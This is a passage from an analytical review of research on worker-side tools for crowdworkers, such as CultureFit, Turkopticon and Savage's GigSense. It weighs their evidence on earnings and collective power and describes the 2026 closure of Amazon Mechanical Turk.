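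Toxtli, Curtis and Savage (2024), in *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers*, tried to reduce searching by notifying workers about suitable tasks. They based the design on chronemics, the study of how people perceive and use time. Researchers in this field distinguish "monochronic" people, who like to do one thing at a time and keep to a schedule, from "polychronic" people, who like to multitask and keep their schedules flexible. They associate the first style with countries such as the United States and Germany, and the second with Latin America, Africa and South Asia. The team, however, classified workers individually with a 14-item questionnaire about multitasking.

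The CultureFit plugin worked on Toloka, another marketplace for small tasks. It notified polychronic workers about tasks even while they were using other websites or programs, and also alerted them to emails, social media and messages from requesters. It notified monochronic workers about tasks only when they were on Toloka and had finished their current task, and it favored tasks that fitted their schedule.

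The team recruited 126 workers, of whom 55, from 24 countries, completed the study. All the dropouts left before the tool was switched on, so it can't have driven them away. The participants worked as usual for a week, then 29 of them used CultureFit for a week while the other 26 carried on without it. Their hourly wages in dollars were:

| Group | Workers | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
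|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polychronic, with CultureFit | 17 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Polychronic, without it | 15 | 0.39 | 1.04 | 1.76 | 1.89 |
| Monochronic, with CultureFit | 12 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| Monochronic, without it | 11 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 1.65 |

The paper's main result is that median wages rose by 258% for polychronic workers who used CultureFit. That percentage is based on the starting median of 19 cents an hour given in the text, but the paper's table gives 16 cents. More importantly, the median for polychronic workers without the tool also rose, by 168%. Toxtli and colleagues found the first increase statistically significant but not the second, and they did not report a test of the difference between the two. In absolute terms, the workers without the tool gained more, at 65 cents an hour compared with about 50. The mean wage of polychronic CultureFit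 users rose by only four cents. These results are weak evidence that the tool increased anyone's earnings.

In the team's charts, polychronic users appear to have completed more tasks in the second week, but the paper reports no statistical test of this. In the survey, polychronic users' median rating of how often they used their strengths at work rose from 4 to 5 out of 5, and no other group's rating changed significantly. CultureFit users reported bigger changes to their schedules than non-users did. Their comments were largely positive, though Toxtli and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

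No group in the CultureFit experiment received ordinary notifications or the version meant for people with the opposite habits. So even if CultureFit helped, the experiment could not show whether the cultural adaptation mattered or whether any notifications would have worked as well.

### Which tools raised earnings

None of the four studies convincingly showed that a tool raised workers' hourly earnings. The Super Turker rule picked out better-paid tasks, but the novices who followed it did not earn significantly more than before. CultureFit changed how some workers felt about their work, but its effect on their pay is unclear. The invisible-labor plugin only measured what workers did.

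Crowd Coach has the best evidence of a practical benefit, although its experiment measured speed rather than earnings. At 60 cents a recording, cutting transcription time from 263 to 184 seconds would raise pay from $8.21 to $11.74 an hour. Workers would gain that much only if they could find enough transcription work and requesters did not lower the price because the work got faster.

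## Whether worker-side tools can shift power from requesters, 2022–2026

Savage hoped that worker-side tools would do more than raise individual wages. On the social network Mastodon, Savage wrote in May 2024 that the Civic A.I. Lab was "making strides in rebalancing power" so that workers would have a say in the future of work. For tools that help people choose tasks, such as TurkScanner, the argument runs roughly as follows:

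1. Requesters have information that workers lack, such as how long a task takes.
2. Tools give workers that information.
3. Informed workers refuse badly paid tasks.
4. Requesters then have to pay more to get their work done.

Amazon calculated hourly rates and showed them only to requesters, which is good evidence that requesters knew more than workers. Tools closed part of this gap. The Super Turker rule picked out better-paid tasks, though TurkScanner's predictions were often far off. Some evidence also suggests that informed workers avoid bad requesters. Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov, the economists who ran the 2014 Turkopticon experiment, also posted work under accounts with different reputations. Accounts with good ratings attracted work about twice as fast as those with bad ones. But at least 12 of the 50 novices who received the Super Turker rule never followed it.

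None of Savage's studies tested whether requesters raised their prices in response.

### How much refusal can achieve

When workers refuse low-paid tasks, the price has to rise only if the requester is in a hurry or too few workers are left. Suppose 100 workers would each do ten of a requester's 1,000 tasks, which take two minutes and pay ten cents each, or $3 an hour. If half of them refuse, the other 50 can do 20 tasks each. The work may take longer, but the requester still pays $100 in total. Mechanical Turk had workers in many countries, and new workers often judged very low pay to be fair, so a requester could usually hope to find someone.

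Well-paid tasks were also scarce, which probably limited how many workers a tool could help at once. This is an inference, because none of Savage's studies measured what happens as more workers follow the same advice. Suppose 200 well-paid, six-minute tasks appear in a day, providing 20 hours of work. Ten people with a good plugin could get two hours each, but a hundred would get only 12 minutes each. Early users would also gain partly by taking tasks that other workers would otherwise have done.

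The tools could still put pressure on requesters if informed workers left the bad tasks undone once the good ones ran out, because low payers would then have to compete. But that requires workers who can afford to wait. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) describes working full time on the site after an illness made it necessary to work from home. Kauffman rejects the suggestion that workers simply chose low pay, writing, "I had no meaningful choice."

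### Turkopticon's turn to organizing

Kauffman became an organizer with Turkopticon in 2020. By then its founders, Irani and Silberman, had stopped relying on the plugin alone. They had subtitled a 2016 paper "Turkopticon and the Trouble with 'Design'". In a history of the project published in December 2025, Irani writes that 20,000 workers a month used Turkopticon to write reviews at its peak. But after ten years, the reviews had not led workers to organize, and Amazon had done nothing about the causes of the problems they described.

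Irani also came to think Amazon was benefiting from the plugin. Volunteers were warning workers about bad requesters and helping them cope, which Amazon could have done itself. Many volunteers burned out. If Irani is right, a worker-side tool can reduce the pressure on a platform to fix its faults by making them easier for workers to tolerate.

In 2019 Irani got a grant and invited everyone who had contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops. Forty workers took part, and some formed a committee to run the project. Irani tried teaching two of them to maintain the software, but it used too many programming languages and systems for beginners to learn quickly. Volunteer engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, took over the code under the workers' direction.

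The committee surveyed workers in 2020 and chose to campaign against "mass rejections", in which a requester rejected a whole batch of finished work. These did the most damage to people with short work histories. If a worker with 500 approved tasks had 100 more rejected, their approval rate fell to 83%, which could shut them out of most work. A worker with 100,000 approved tasks would still have a rate of 99.9%. In a 2021 petition, the committee asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker in a mass rejection, and suggested ten a day. With that limit, the newer worker's rate would have fallen only to 98%.

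A few thousand people signed, and Amazon met the organizers but did not change the rule. In 2022 a company called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks because of an error in its own code. Workers lost only $700 in pay, but the rejections also counted against their approval rates. Six months later Amazon's representatives admitted the rejections were wrong but refused to compensate anyone. AI Insights was by then using another name, which can let a requester escape its bad reviews, and one of the representatives asked the organizers whether they knew the new name.

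Better wage information would not have solved this problem, and it could not protect workers from Amazon itself. In May 2024 hundreds of workers lost access to their accounts, probably because of a fault in Amazon's payment system, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation*. Organizing did help with suspensions. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organizer, wrote in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that the group had helped more than 1,000 workers fix mistaken suspensions.

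Irani and Pawloski are describing their own project, but Irani's admission that the campaign failed to win its demands makes her account more credible. Her account also suggests a reply to those who see plugins as a distraction from organizing, because the plugin gave organizers a way to reach Turkopticon's reviewers, who were scattered and mostly anonymous.

### Making requesters responsible

Whiting and colleagues' Fair Work script made requesters responsible for paying at least the minimum wage, so it did not depend on workers refusing work. It used workers' own reports of their time to top up any pay below that minimum. If a task paid 50 cents and the workers' combined estimate was five minutes, the reward came to $6 an hour, and the script would add about ten cents to reach $7.25.

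The system relied on workers reporting their time honestly, as they largely did in the team's tests, even though a longer time could mean a larger bonus. Combining workers' answers would limit the effect of one exaggerated time, but not of many. A harder problem was that using the script was voluntary, so a requester who underpaid on purpose could ignore both it and the version of TurkScanner proposed for requesters.

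### Savage's tools for joint action

Savage's later work moved from helping individuals choose tasks to helping groups act together. Savage's abstract for a keynote at a data-mining conference in March 2024, *Unveiling AI-Driven Collective Action for a Worker Centric Future*, calls collective action "a potent method" for improving conditions on platforms such as Upwork, Mechanical Turk and Toloka. Savage argued that it was still rare because existing systems did too little to help workers understand their problems, plan solutions and carry them out.

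The lab built a tool for each stage. GigSousveillance lets workers collect data about their own jobs and measure how widespread a problem is. GigSense draws on Reddit posts and app reviews to help workers identify problems they share, and uses a large language model to help them understand those problems and propose solutions. GigAction then guides them through carrying out a solution. Kashif Imteyaz is first author of the GigSense paper.

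Savage said in Northeastern University's *Northeastern researcher creates AI tools that help gig workers solve problems* that the tools strengthen workers' negotiating power and that the lab focuses on helping them decide what to "bargain for with the companies". The lab planned to recruit workers through social media groups and then move them onto its own platforms.

Savage also won a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty, to develop such tools. The first step is "giving workers access to their own workplace data", Savage said in Northeastern University's *How do we protect workers' rights in the age of AI?*. By comparing records, a hundred workers might see that a missing payment is part of a pattern and not a one-off error, which one worker cannot tell alone. AI would then suggest what to do, and the workers would decide. The project also includes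 teaching workers and unions how AI might affect their jobs.

This approach answers part of the objection about refusal, because workers acting together can ask for changes that no individual could obtain by turning down tasks. But Savage's abstract mentions experiments and long-term deployments without giving results, so it does not show that the tools have won any concessions. Turkopticon's campaign suggests that planning may not be the main obstacle, since Amazon refused even after the organizers had identified a problem, agreed on a solution and met the company to discuss it.

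Irani points out that US antitrust law treats independent contractors as businesses, so workers who agree on what to charge could be accused of price fixing. An AI assistant that helped them coordinate a demand for higher pay might expose them to the same risk.

### Watching the people in charge

GigSousveillance takes its name from "sousveillance", in which people monitor those who have power over them. For *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (2024), De Los Santos, Do, Savage and colleagues interviewed 16 people who found work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. None knew the word, but all already did some of this monitoring, such as looking up a client on Google or LinkedIn. Nine used what they found to avoid scams.

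The team then showed them mockups of three tools: a dashboard of client reviews, a wellness tracker and a tracker for unpaid work based on Toxtli and colleagues' research. Three participants had already used time trackers because clients insisted, and eight liked the idea of using such tools for their own benefit. But one worker said, "I feel like I'd get depressed seeing how much unpaid work I do." Another said it could feel "hopeless" and "condescending" because well-paid work was hard to find. These responses raise a serious objection to tools that give workers information without any way to act on it.

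Participants also worried that monitoring a client would look like distrust, break a confidentiality agreement or violate the platform's rules. Some wanted to tell clients before monitoring them. One recalled being underpaid by a client with a five-star rating and said workers felt unable to give any client a lower rating. More generally, workers who depend on a client's goodwill may not review that client honestly. The study cannot show how common these views are, and the participants were reacting to mockups rather than using a working tool.

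Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Gig2Gether* by testing a working prototype for a week. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Texas at Austin, recruited 16 workers from three platforms, each offering a different kind of work. Participants could upload their income and expenses, see trends in their own earnings, plan their work and share stories with people on other platforms.

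Workers used the system to support each other and to think about their finances. They said they would share data and stories with policymakers, especially about pay and safety. Their other ideas, such as working out together how a platform's algorithm behaves, were hopes for a later version. The study followed sixteen people for one week, which was enough to show that workers were willing to share data but not enough to show whether sharing it gave them more power.

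Hsieh and colleagues give an example in which data did affect pay. The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich analyzed Uber and Lyft's data on drivers in New York City and proposed a minimum pay standard, which the city adopted. The city could impose the standard on the companies, so drivers did not have to refuse badly paid rides for it to work. But the economists used the companies' own records. Researchers without access to them have had to rely on smaller surveys of workers, and tools like Gig2Gether could help fill that gap.

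### Invisible labor in Congress

US Senator Ed Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and six other members of Congress cited Savage's research in a letter of 13 September 2023 to the heads of nine companies, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google (Senator Markey's office, 2023). In July 2025 Savage wrote on Mastodon about having met Markey and being proud that he had cited "my research on the invisible labor powering AI".

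In their letter, the lawmakers cited Toxtli and colleagues' paper to say that data workers spend "as much as a third" of their time on unpaid activities such as searching for tasks and communicating with requesters. This matches the paper's headline figure, but the lawmakers applied it to data workers in general, while the study covered 100 Mechanical Turk workers. They also cited Hara and colleagues for a median wage of $1.77 an hour.

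In the letter, the lawmakers cited this evidence in asking whether the companies ran trials to estimate how long a task takes, and whether their estimates allowed for training, messages to requesters and breaks. They asked for answers by 11 October 2023. Civil society groups later complained of the companies' "failure to adequately answer", Computer Weekly reported. The research had helped put unpaid time on lawmakers' agenda, but the letter could not compel companies to pay for it. In September 2026 Kauffman wrote that the United States still had no comprehensive federal framework to protect data workers.

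### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new customers on Mechanical Turk on 30 July 2026. Amazon said in its notice, "Existing users will not be impacted by this change." But on 25 August, news broke that the whole site would close on 30 September. Amazon said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment".

According to Kauffman, only a fraction of users saw the yellow banner announcing the closure, and most of the workers Kauffman encountered heard about it from each other. Amazon's email arrived on 27 August, about a month before people lost the income. Kauffman asks who is responsible for the people whose work made AI possible, and calls on readers to press their representatives for protection.

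Pawloski wrote after the closure that it was "bittersweet, but not unexpected", because Amazon had neglected the site for years while competitors such as Outlier, Mercor and Prolific grew. Pawloski also said that some requesters, including insurance and travel companies, were scrambling for alternatives, as reported in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The argument for worker-side tools had focused on the imbalance between workers and requesters, but Amazon could shut out both groups by closing the site.

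The closure also left plugins built for Mechanical Turk with no tasks to work on. TurkerView and Turkopticon attached reviews to requesters on the site's pages, and TurkScanner's model relied on details such as the number of tasks left in a HIT group. Adapting them to another platform would require new code and probably new timings and reviews. The general approach can work elsewhere, since CultureFit ran on Toloka, which had also introduced its own predictions of hourly earnings.

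It is less clear whether such plugins would work on the platforms now hiring data workers, and there seems to be no published test of them on Outlier, Mercor or Prolific. The Next Web describes the newer companies as selling "curated workforces and expert annotation". If a company assigns tasks to people it has selected, a plugin may have no open list of tasks to compare. Platforms could also forbid plugins, and some participants in De Los Santos and colleagues' study thought monitoring would be impractical without a platform's permission.

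Turkopticon was better prepared for this as an organization than as a piece of software. In 2024 its organizers decided to support data workers on every platform, and Pawloski says they have since extended their help beyond Mechanical Turk. Workers in the European Union may also gain some legal protection from the Platform Work Directive, which covers platforms for small tasks and gave member countries until December 2026 to adopt rules on employment status and algorithmic management.

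Savage does not appear to have commented publicly on the closure. The concern about workers' access to their own data still applies, because people who used the site can view their transaction history only until 28 January 2027, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026).
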